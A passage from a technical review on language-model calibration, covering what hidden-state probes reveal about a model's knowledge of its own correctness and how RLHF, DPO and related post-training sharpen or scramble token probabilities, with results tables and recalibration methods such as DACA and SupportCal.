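In several of these experiments, a probe separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence did. It is tempting to conclude that the model has a good estimate of its own reliability and misreports it. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. A probe predicts which of the model's answers to new questions are right.
2. So the hidden states contain information about which answers are right.
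3. That information is the model's own estimate of its chance of being right.
4. The model's stated confidence comes from that estimate, so a poor number is a distorted report of a good one.

A successful probe is enough for someone who only wants better confidence scores. But its AUROC can't establish that the model has an internal estimate of whether its answer is correct, or that its stated confidence comes from that estimate, and both must be true for the stated confidence to be distorted.

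*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) explains the difficulty by comparing correctness with refusal. The model produces a refusal itself, so its hidden states must encode whether it will refuse. Whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as on the answer, and the hidden states need not encode it. A probe could still predict correctness from something else in the hidden states, such as the subject of the question.

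### What the labels can teach a probe

A probe is trained on labels the evaluator supplies, and it can fit them by chance when it has many more values to draw on than answers to learn from. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, started from 24,576 hidden values per answer, and one of the question sets had only 680 answers. Evaluators therefore test probes on new questions.

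A probe that works on new questions may still have learned a rule that the model itself never uses. A *control task* tests for this by replacing the real labels with arbitrary ones that a probe could still learn. For example, the evaluator could toss a coin for each topic and give every question on that topic the resulting label. The model can't have represented the coin tosses, so if a probe predicts these labels on new questions, the hidden states must identify the topic and the probe must have learned the link from topic to label during its own training. A correctness probe is more convincing if it is much more accurate than the probe trained on the arbitrary labels.

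The labels can also be systematically wrong. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) gives the example of an answer key that lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so other correct answers count as errors. A probe can then learn which kinds of question have incomplete answer keys. Kirin found a different fault in the labels for a set of grade-school mathematics problems. With a limit of 224 tokens per answer, 60.6% of the answers counted as correct. With a limit of 448, 94.2% of the answers that a program could read were correct. A probe trained on the first set of labels would partly have learned to predict which answers would reach the token limit before they were finished.

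### Question difficulty and visible text

A probe can also succeed by recognising hard questions. Seo and colleagues separate *question-awareness*, which relies on information available to anyone who reads the question, from *self-awareness*, which relies on information about the model. They estimate self-awareness as the probe's score minus the score from question-side information alone. This counts any overlap between the two kinds of information as question-awareness, so it may underestimate what the model represents about itself.

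Earlier sections described text-only baselines, classifiers that matched some probes using only the words of the question or visible features of the answer. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal*, the strongest baseline used features of the prompt, including a coarse category of difficulty. Using hidden states improved accuracy in predicting correctness by 2.4 percentage points overall, which was within the variation between test folds, and reduced it by 2.5 points on questions about obscure subjects.

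*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) used a much stronger baseline for two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The baseline combined the prompt, the text and form of the answer, token probabilities and agreement among samples. The models recalled the official identifiers of cybersecurity weaknesses and attack techniques in one task and took a multiple-choice test on cybersecurity in the other.

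| Model | AUROC gained on recall | AUROC gained on multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.002 | 0.029 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.004 | 0.060 |

The hidden states alone predicted errors better on the recall task, but they added less to the baseline there. For Qwen, the identifiers in the answer already gave an AUROC of 0.983, which left little room for improvement. When the baseline for Llama on multiple choice also included the full text of the response, the gain from hidden states fell to 0.039 (95% interval 0.026 to 0.052). Hidden states therefore carried some extra information, but much less than one would infer from a probe's AUROC alone.

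Comparing two answers to the same question rules out question difficulty as an explanation for a probe's success. Kirin did this with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token, using logic puzzles with the answers True, False and Unknown. In an earlier version of the test, the probe read everything up to the final-answer line. An audit found that 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by that point, so the probe could have been checking an answer instead of predicting one.

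The new test used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and only from answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probability. On 1,164 further questions, token probability combined with simple features of the question did about as well as the probe. But in 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, which the question's difficulty can't explain.

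The visible text might explain the probe's success, however. A language model that Kirin trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, which means much of the signal was available to any capable reader.

### A second model as a control

If a probe detects information that only one model has, probes on other models' hidden states should predict that model's errors less well. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The study gave all three models the same questions and trained probes on each model's hidden states to predict whether one target model would answer correctly. On the full test sets, probes on the other models generally did about as well as the target's own probe.

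One reason is that models tend to fail on the same questions. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a sign that one will fail is also a sign that the other will. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

On factual questions of this kind, the target's own probe did better for all three models. In a repeat that added a 32-billion-parameter rival, the probe's advantage in AUROC, averaged over layers, was 0.015 to 0.034. It had no advantage on mathematics, and the rival probes usually did better on grade-school problems. This makes sense if factual errors depend on what a particular model has memorised, while errors in mathematics depend more on the structure of the problem.

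The size of the factual advantage is hard to interpret. On these questions the rival is right exactly when the target is wrong, so any sign of the rival's success is misleading evidence about the target. This handicap probably widens the gap. But it can arise only if hidden states contain something specific to one model, so the result still counts against the view that probes read only the question.

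### Transfer to other subjects

A probe that detects a general estimate of reliability should also work on subjects outside its training data, but the error probes of Orgad and colleagues worked on new tasks only when those tasks needed similar skills. Servedio (2025) adds that many earlier studies trained their probes on unrealistic synthetic statements, which limits how well those probes judge text that a model writes.

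Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, tested 12 models on four multiple-choice question sets. Using 50 labelled questions, they subtracted the average hidden state of wrong answers from the average hidden state of right answers, and used this direction to score answers. On three sets that test knowledge, the direction did worse than the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters in all 36 comparisons, by 3.4 to 26.0 points. The directions from these three sets agreed with each other, and Armstrong and colleagues conclude that these directions mostly reflect the model's choice of answer.

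On TruthfulQA, the direction was more accurate than the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. It was nearly perpendicular to the directions from the other sets. A direction based on the answers alone kept 96% of the original's accuracy and also worked on separate true and false statements. The models therefore seem to have represented whether a statement sounded true, but in most of them this had too little influence on which answer they chose.

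### Information that the model doesn't use

A probe can easily read information that has no effect on what the model does. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a task with about 50 candidate answers. When the model answered incorrectly, a probe on its final layer still identified the correct answer 74% of the time.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) inserted wrong intermediate results into multi-step arithmetic problems. Its probes detected the inserted errors with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants, but the same scores were close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. However, the paper trained its probes to recognise inserted errors, not to predict wrong final answers. A probe trained to predict wrong final answers might have found a different signal in the same hidden states.

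Correlations alone can't show whether a model uses a signal. The evaluator has to intervene, usually by *steering*, which means adding a direction to the hidden states, as Miao and Ungar did. If the model uses the signal, its behaviour should change in the predicted way. Kirin tried steering along directions from earlier probes on the same model, along with several other interventions, and none of them improved the model's answers. The signal could still play a role, since an estimate of reliability could affect how confident a model sounds without improving its reasoning.

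### Criteria for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling a representation in a language model belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. For a confidence probe, the belief would be that a particular answer is right.

A representation is accurate if it is mostly right about matters the model can be expected to know. Many correctness probes do well on this criterion, but they are trained on labels that reward accuracy, so their success is only weak evidence about whether the model has a belief.

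Coherence means that the representation respects logic and the rules of probability. In the Volvo example in the last section, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of 0.465 and "Volvo" only 0.080. If Volvo Buses makes the vehicle, then so does Volvo, so "Volvo" should score at least as high, and these scores are incoherent as probabilities. One example doesn't show whether correctness probes are coherent in general, and few studies of them test for it.

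Uniformity means that the same representation works across subjects. The transfer results suggest that correctness probes meet this criterion only in part.

A representation meets the criterion of use if it helps guide the model's behaviour. This criterion matters most for the claim that stated confidence is a distorted report, because the claim requires the stated number to come from the representation. Whether the model answers or abstains should also depend on a belief about reliability, and this behaviour is easier to study.

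### Do models use confidence to decide when to abstain?

Kumaran and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 SimpleQA questions converted to multiple choice with four options. The models first had to answer every question. The researchers recorded the token probability of each answer, adjusted by temperature scaling, and then showed the model its answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence levels.

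In the second phase, they added a fifth option for abstaining and told the models to use it if no answer was clearly correct.

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | ECE of stated confidence, before and after isotonic regression | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.241, 0.018 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.266, 0.001 | 57% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.159, 0.032 | 82% |
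| Qwen 80B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.187, 0.005 | 44% |

Recalibration nearly eliminated the ECE of stated confidence, but GPT-4o's recalibrated confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than model B's constant. Token probability was clearly more informative, though how informative is less certain because the paper also reports AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.90 for it on a separate set of calibration questions.

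Both measures predicted abstention. GPT-4o was about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain in the second phase when its token probability in the first was 0.1 higher. In all four models, each measure improved the prediction even when the other was already included. This held after adjusting for the question's difficulty and subject matter, and after recalibrating the stated confidence.

Stated confidence therefore adds information to token probability, which a noisier copy of it could not do. It could be a second noisy measurement of some underlying quantity, or it could reflect something else, such as general caution. Either way, it predicts the model's behavior better than its weak relation to correctness would suggest.

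In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma along a direction they found by comparing cases where the model strongly preferred its best answer over abstaining with cases where that preference was weak. Pushing the hidden states one way along this direction made Gemma abstain on 66.5% of questions, and pushing them the other way reduced this to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%.

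The paper attributes 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers. But the model abstains when abstaining has the highest probability, so this shift is almost the same thing as the decision it is supposed to explain. The direction also came from preferences between answering and abstaining. The experiment therefore shows that the direction controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that the model first estimates its reliability and then acts on the estimate.

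In the fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, though Gemma did so reliably only with a reworded prompt. The models did not apply the thresholds exactly. When GPT-4o's token probability was 80%, it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%. For DeepSeek, the corresponding threshold was about 76%, close to the ideal 80%.

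Finally, they trained probes on Gemma's hidden states at the last token before its answer. The probes explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% in token probability, but they predicted correctness poorly. The best correctness probe had an AUROC of 0.59, slightly below the 0.63 for token probability. After removing the part of its score explained by the two confidence measures, the remainder predicted abstention no better than chance (0.51).

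Something else in the hidden states, which Kumaran and colleagues could not identify, predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77 after they accounted for both confidence measures. Gemma's decisions thus depended on signals that fit the criterion of use much better than the criterion of accuracy, whereas correctness probes usually find signals that fit the accuracy criterion better.

### Signals that come apart during a conversation

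If every measure of confidence reflected the same internal estimate, they should all respond alike to new evidence. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested this by continuing the conversation after the model's first answer. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and 200 trivia questions. The user's second message asked again, agreed with the answer, or disputed it and offered either a wrong answer or the right one.

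Tran measured stated confidence, token probability (the geometric mean over the answer), P(True), and the output of a probe. The probe learned to predict correctness from the first answers, and Tran then kept its weights fixed. The average changes from the first answer to the second were:

| User's second message | Stated confidence | Token probability | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
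| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Disputes, offers a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Disputes, offers the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

Two signals' averages can move in opposite directions even if one signal is a monotone distortion of the other, because the distortion may shrink some changes and enlarge others. But a fixed monotone distortion can't turn a rise into a fall within a single conversation. In a pilot with the same model, token probability rose and stated confidence fell in 51 of 200 conversations after the user only asked again. So the two signals can't be fixed monotone functions of the same quantity, although the distortion might have changed between the first answer and the second.

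The signals also differed in how well they ranked the answers, both before and after the user offered a wrong one:

| Signal | AUROC, first answer | AUROC, after the user offers a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Token probability | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Probe | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.85 | 0.86 |

On the first answers alone, stated confidence looked nearly useless and the other three measures looked equally good. But after the user made a wrong suggestion, stated confidence was more informative than the probe.

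Tran argues that the probe tracks whether the model sticks with its answer, not whether the answer is true. When the user asked again and the model repeated a mistake, the probe's output rose by 0.38 on average. Some of that rise came from testing the probe on questions it was trained on. On questions it had not seen, the rise was 0.32 (95% interval 0.26 to 0.39), and none of the probes Tran trained on shuffled labels showed a rise that large.

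The result also held for Llama-3-8B, with a smaller rise of 0.20, but not for the other four models checked on new questions. The probe's output fell on repeated mistakes for Mistral 7B and Phi-4. But the probes ranked first answers reasonably well in every model, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.85, so good performance on first answers didn't show how a probe would behave after the user replied.

### Ignorance relative to an observer

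A probe's failure shows only that this probe couldn't extract the information, and another method might. Similarly, an encrypted message contains all of the original text, but a reader without the key can't recover it.

The useful quantity is how much an observer can improve on a constant forecast. Let s be the signals the observer can see, y the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), ā the overall accuracy, and F the set of rules the observer is able to fit, including constants. For the Brier score, the usable information is

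$$U = \bar a(1-\bar a) - \min_{f \in F} \mathrm{E}\,\bigl(f(s) - y\bigr)^2$$

If F contains every possible rule, U is the resolution of s. A model is genuinely ignorant of its own reliability, relative to this observer, if U is zero. In practice, a U too small to affect any decision is equivalent to zero.

For model C, U is zero for someone who sees only the stated confidence and 0.072 for someone who can probe the hidden states. For model D, U is zero for both. The model's own output layer is also limited in what it can extract from the hidden states, so it can fail to use a signal that a probe finds.

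### Why a failed probe is not proof

A linear probe can miss information that the network represents clearly. Suppose two hidden values are each +1 or −1 at random, and an answer is right exactly when they are equal. Their product identifies every right answer, but any weighted sum of them has an AUROC of 0.5. A probe may also be trained on the wrong layer or token, or on too few labelled answers to find a weak signal among thousands of hidden values.

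A null result is stronger evidence against a signal when the probe was more likely to detect one if it existed. Suppose an evaluator thinks a signal is as likely to exist as not, and the probe wrongly reports a signal 5% of the time when there is none. If the probe would detect a real signal 80% of the time, a null result lowers the chance that one exists from 50% to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.95), or about 17%. If it would detect a real signal 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 42%.

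To help tell which case applies, the evaluator can run a positive control by adding an artificial signal of known strength to the hidden states and checking whether the same procedure finds it. Trying other layers, nonlinear probes and other signals, such as sampling agreement, also makes a null result more convincing. Kumaran and colleagues' AUROC of 0.59 comes from linear probes at one token of one model, so it is good evidence about what a simple probe could detect just before Gemma answered, but much weaker evidence about anything else.

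### Hard cases

A firmly held false belief may reflect ignorance rather than overconfidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.97, and 90 are right. The other ten are misconceptions that the evaluator cannot distinguish from knowledge with any signal it can measure. Recalibration should lower the confidence of all 100 answers to 0.90, which corrects a small distortion. The model is still genuinely ignorant of which ten are false, because no observer with these signals could identify them.

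Some errors seem to be of this kind. Chi and colleagues (2025), cited by Ashuach and colleagues, found that when a model recalls a wrong fact, its internal states are indistinguishable from those behind correct answers. But on TruthfulQA, Armstrong and colleagues could often detect misconceptions that the model's output favoured.

In Tran's experiment, abstention also gave some warning of errors that the model kept repeating. Qwen2.5-7B got 81 questions wrong twice. Asking again up to the fifth turn corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. But when Tran offered the option to abstain, the model took it on 94% of these questions, compared with 62% of those it had got right twice. Treated as a two-valued signal of error, abstention has an AUROC of (1 + 0.94 − 0.62)/2 = 0.66.

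When nobody could predict an outcome, such as a fair coin toss, ignorance isn't a fault, and recalibration fixes everything that can be fixed. An AUROC of 0.5 doesn't show whether the questions are unpredictable or the model is missing something. If a better-informed forecaster does well on the same questions, the outcomes were at least partly predictable.

Whether a model is ignorant can depend on when it is tested, because some knowledge appears only after reasoning. Suppose a model is asked whether 7,387 is prime. The digits determine the answer, but a model that has just read them may have no usable information about whether its answer will be right. After a few lines of division, it may find that 7,387 = 83 × 89, and it then has good reason to be confident.

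*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* compared confidence before and after solving on nine question sets. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models. Stated confidence was better calibrated and more informative afterwards in nearly every setting, with the largest gains in mathematics. For the open models, the best probe also beat stated confidence at both stages:

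| Subject | Probe's AUROC advantage before solving | After solving |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Logic | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Since stated confidence generally improved and the probe still outperformed it, the information in the hidden states probably grew as well. But between the stages the model had done more computation, and there was now a particular answer to assess. A probe that finds nothing at the end of the question therefore shows only that the model was ignorant at that point.

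The paper also trained predictors to imitate the after-solving probes, using hidden states from before solving. The predictors recovered much of the improvement in calibration. This doesn't show that the later information was present from the start, because calibration can improve without any gain in discrimination.

In the last case, the signal is reliably inverted, as in the reversed version of model A, which has an AUROC of 0.20. An observer who can fit a decreasing mapping can recover all the information, so this isn't ignorance. It isn't a monotone distortion either, because the order has changed.

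A measure with an AUROC below 0.5 can still predict errors if it is reversed, which Goel and colleagues overlook when they describe such AUROCs as "genuinely non-predictive". In the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, a measure of uncertainty in the output had an AUROC of 0.308 for detecting their inserted errors. Reversed, it would score 0.692. Users need labelled answers to learn which direction the measure runs, and the reversal has to hold on new questions before they can rely on it. Without labels, they can't tell whether a high value points to a correct answer or an error, so the measure is no more useful to them than a constant.

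## How post-training changes token probabilities

OpenAI's plot of GPT-4 before and after post-training doesn't show whether the training distorted the model's probabilities or destroyed the information in them. The mathematics of reward training shows how either could happen.

### Reward with a penalty for change

In RLHF, a separate reward model learns from people's judgements which answers they prefer, and then scores the language model's answers. Training raises the average score, while a penalty keeps the language model close to where it started. For a single question, let π₀(y) be the base model's probability for answer y, π(y) the probability after training and r(y) the reward. Training looks for the π that maximizes

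$$\mathrm{E}_\pi[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{E}_\pi\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

where both averages are over answers drawn from the trained model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

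$$\beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{E}_\pi\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right]$$

The first term is fixed. The average in the second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The optimum is therefore π\*, the base probability multiplied by exp(reward/β). Real training stops short of the optimum, and developers usually start from a model that has already learned to follow instructions. The formula still shows which way the probabilities move.

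For a question with two possible answers, it becomes a statement about log-odds:

$$\text{log-odds after} = \text{log-odds before} + \frac{r_1 - r_2}{\beta}$$

Training can change how questions rank by the model's confidence, depending on how the reward gap, r₁ − r₂, varies between questions.

### Sharpening, and a reward for coming first

If the reward rises linearly with the base model's log-probability, with slope α, then π\* is proportional to π₀ raised to the power 1 + α/β, so training multiplies all log-odds by 1 + α/β. This only sharpens the distribution, and temperature scaling with T = 1 + α/β reverses it exactly. For example, a temperature of 2.5 reverses the sharpening caused by a slope of 1.5β.

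If the base model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.7, for example, the log-odds are 0.85. The reward gap adds 1.5 × 0.85 = 1.27, for a total of 2.12, and the probability becomes 0.89. Dividing 2.12 by 2.5 gives the base model's log-odds of 0.85 again.

Raters generally prefer correct answers, and a calibrated base model's more probable answers are more often correct, so we should expect some sharpening. With two answers, if the reward gap depends only on the base log-odds and rises with them, the order of the log-odds is preserved even when the relation isn't linear, but adjusting the temperature may not reverse the change.

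Now suppose the reward model has a quirk and adds 0.8β to whichever answer comes first in the list. The log-odds of the preferred answer rise by 0.8 when it comes first and fall by 0.8 when it comes second. The table shows both kinds of reward for a calibrated base model, so the base probability is also the chance that the answer is right:

| Base probability | Place in the list | After sharpening | After the reward for coming first |
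|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | first | 0.996 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | second | 0.996 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | first | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 0.7 | second | 0.89 | 0.51 |

Sharpening keeps the answers in the same order, but the reward for coming first puts some answers with a 0.7 chance of being right above others with a 0.9 chance. If the four kinds of question are equally common, AUROC is 0.66 for both the base model and the sharpened one, but 0.58 after the reward for coming first. The best order-preserving mapping replaces the last column with 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, which reduces ECE to zero but leaves only half of the original resolution. An evaluator who looked only at ECE after recalibration could not tell this case from pure sharpening.

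The model's output still contains the information, and an evaluator who knows the order of the options can recover all of it by subtracting or adding 0.8. A reward for length, tone or formatting could distort the output in a similar way, and the evaluator may not know which feature to correct for.

### Why small penalties produce near-certainty

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Its loss treats σ(β × shift) as the chance that a rater prefers the first answer, where the shift is the change in log-odds between the two answers since training began. If raters prefer the first answer 80% of the time, the loss is lowest when β × shift equals ln 4, the log-odds of 0.8, so training multiplies the odds between the answers by 4^(1/β), or about a million when β = 0.1. If raters always prefer the same answer, a larger shift always lowers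 the loss, so the odds keep growing until training stops.

If a model initially gave both answers equal probability, this training would make it choose the first almost every time, even though one rater in five prefers the second. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this preference collapse. They argue that it spreads to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is right.

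### The first results, 2022 and 2023

Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested an RLHF model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful and harmless. Its probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on three evaluations. Because the same temperature worked on all three, the result is stronger evidence of a common sharpening than three separately fitted temperatures would be. However, they showed only calibration curves for this model, and the position example shows that a model can lose discrimination even when its calibration curve is repaired. They also warned that more intensive RL might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't fix.

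The GPT-4 report gave an ECE of 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 afterwards, on part of the MMLU exam questions. Its plot covers the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one. If the model was simply too confident in its choices, the excess probability on the chosen option equals the combined shortfall on the other three. Averaging over all four options then gives half the ECE for the chosen answers alone, which would be about 0.15. OpenAI didn't test whether adjusting the temperature would restore calibration. It also didn't report AUROC or a Brier score for either version, and the plot can't show whether discrimination changed.

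In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured LLaMA-7B's ECE at separate stages of post-training, using ordinary text, the names of people and things in Wikipedia sentences, and MMLU. Instruction tuning, which is supervised training on example requests and responses, generally made calibration worse, and more so with longer training. Calibration worsened most with Alpaca, a set of similar, machine-written examples, and less with more varied examples written by volunteers. Three further rounds of RLHF on the Alpaca-tuned model did not make calibration significantly worse.

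This doesn't show that RLHF is harmless in general. Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and their own instruction-tuning experiments had shown that LoRA limits the damage to calibration. They also didn't measure discrimination. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues did in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), and found that RLHF also lowered AUC.

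### Why base models tend to be calibrated

Pretraining uses the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, so a miscalibrated model could reduce its loss by correcting its confidence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend this argument from single tokens to the meanings of whole answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and measured sampling agreement, which estimates the total token probability of all the wordings of the most frequent answer.

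Suppose a model is 70% confident on some set of questions but only 60% accurate. It could lower its loss by multiplying the probability of every wording of its leading answer by some factor below 1 and then rescaling. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind, with a factor that depends only on the model's confidence, lowers the loss. Reward training also multiplies probabilities by a factor, exp(reward/β), but this factor serves to raise the reward, whether or not the result is calibrated.

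They expect pretraining to remove these errors only when the model can easily predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. A model can plausibly do this for "What is the capital of France?" but not for a problem that takes a page of working.

More than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, largely supported this. Nearly all the base models, regardless of size, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many instruction-tuned models were not well calibrated, and most of those were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the base model and the version with only supervised training were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO.

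Reasoning also made calibration worse, even without reward training. On grade-school mathematics, base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a weak plurality of the samples. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on these problems, but overconfident on harder ones. A single temperature would not correct both errors, because lowering the models' confidence on the harder problems would worsen their underconfidence on the easier ones.

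All these results concern calibration error. The theorem doesn't guarantee discrimination either, since model B satisfies the theorem's condition with a constant confidence that matches its accuracy.

### "Calibratable" models

Xiao and colleagues divide models into calibratable and non-calibratable ones, which sounds like the distinction between distorted confidence and genuine ignorance. The threshold is the highest accuracy a model can have with an ECE of zero, say 60%. A model below it is calibratable, because training could bring its ECE to zero without lowering its accuracy. A model above it is non-calibratable, because no model that accurate has an ECE of zero.

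The two distinctions differ because models A and D have the same accuracy, and so always fall on the same side of the threshold, even though only A's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The threshold also doesn't limit what recalibration can do, since replacing every confidence with the model's overall accuracy brings ECE to zero without changing any answers. The non-calibratable regime can therefore only describe a difficulty in training a model's weights.

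Their experiments used four preference-trained models. They fine-tuned each on 3,000 multiple-choice questions and tested it on 2,000 others from the same collections:

| Model | ECE after preference training | ECE with temperature scaling | ECE after fine-tuning | Accuracy before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62%, 64% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43%, 45% |
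| OLMo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62%, 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63%, 65% |

After temperature scaling, Xiao and colleagues got an ECE of 0.113 for the Tulu model, while Jin and colleagues got 0.022 for the same model with a temperature fitted on similar questions. The higher error may therefore mostly reflect how Xiao and colleagues fitted their temperature, rather than damage that a mapping can't repair. Fine-tuning could also have made the model's confidence more or less informative, but Xiao and colleagues didn't report AUROC or a Brier score. A low ECE doesn't show that confidence is informative. For example, when they trained a model only to reduce ECE, it ended up guessing at random, with an ECE near zero and 25% accuracy.

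### Borrowing the base model's scale

If post-training mainly sharpens a calibrated base model, comparing the two models should be enough to find the right temperature without labelled answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called DACA. It chooses the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's, using only questions on which both models choose the same option.

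Without the restriction, a few questions on which the two models disagree can make the fitted temperature much too high. Suppose there are two options, and the base model gives the post-trained model's choice a probability of 0.3. No temperature can lower the post-trained model's probability for that choice below 0.5, so the closest match is an infinite temperature.

For a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, DACA reduced average ECE across MMLU's 57 subjects from 0.237 to 0.086, compared with 0.097 for temperature scaling with a small set of labelled answers. DACA also reduced GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions from 0.212 to 0.070, using a base version of Gemma as the reference. This improvement shows that GPT-4o's probabilities were too extreme by a fairly uniform factor. It doesn't show that GPT-4o had preserved its own base model's knowledge, because the Gemma reference has no special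 connection to GPT-4o.

The most useful comparison follows an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model through three kinds of post-training. The last, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewards answers that a program can check. The table gives scores on medical questions before and after DACA:

| Post-training | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.149, then 0.046 | 0.237, then 0.213 |
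| Supervised and DPO | 0.251, then 0.054 | 0.282, then 0.212 |
| Supervised, DPO and RLVR | 0.252, then 0.060 | 0.282, then 0.212 |

Luo and colleagues' Brier scores provide indirect evidence about discrimination, since they didn't measure AUROC here. DPO raised the Brier score by 0.045, and rescaling with a single temperature removed the whole increase. The recalibrated score is mostly uncertainty minus resolution, and it hardly changed between the stages. DPO therefore seems to have distorted the confidence scale without losing much information. The scores could still hide a small loss, because a rise in accuracy from 57% to 60% would lower the uncertainty term by 0.005 and offset an equal fall in resolution.

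### Where the two models disagree

Post-training must do more than sharpen the base model's probabilities, because sharpening alone never changes which option is most probable, and base models and their post-trained versions often choose different answers. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared many such pairs and found a median disagreement rate of 29% on medical questions and 47% on mathematics problems. Some of these changes may be corrections, and a small shift is enough to change the answer when the base model's top options were almost equally probable. But the shifts clearly differ from question to question.

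Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, looked for where post-trained models diverge from their base models. They applied the output layer to each layer's hidden states to see which option the model favoured at that point. When the base and post-trained models agreed on the answer, they stayed close at every layer, but the post-trained model ended up more confident, which the paper calls confidence drift. When the models disagreed, their predictions diverged sharply at one of the middle layers, which the paper calls process drift.

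Confidence drift resembles sharpening, and process drift resembles the question-specific shifts that can scramble the order. Dual-Align, later renamed DiCal, adjusts for both but still produces a single temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced ECE from 0.108 to 0.029, compared with 0.078 for DACA and 0.015 with labelled answers. A single temperature can't undo shifts that differ between questions, so these figures don't show whether process drift lost information.

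SupportCal keeps the questions that DACA discards and weights each by how much support the post-trained model's choice has from the base model and from other base models. If the base model assigns probability 0.4 to its own top choice and 0.3 to the post-trained model's choice, the latter's relative support is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Average ECE fell from 0.067 with DACA to 0.051 on medical questions, and from 0.078 to 0.057 on mathematics. SupportCal also shows that a single question has a finite best temperature exactly when the average of the post-trained model's logits, weighted by the base model's probabilities, exceeds their plain average. With four options, this can hold even when the models disagree, such as when the base model's top choice is a close second for the post-trained model. The paper evaluates calibration only by ECE.

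### Letting the base model judge the answers

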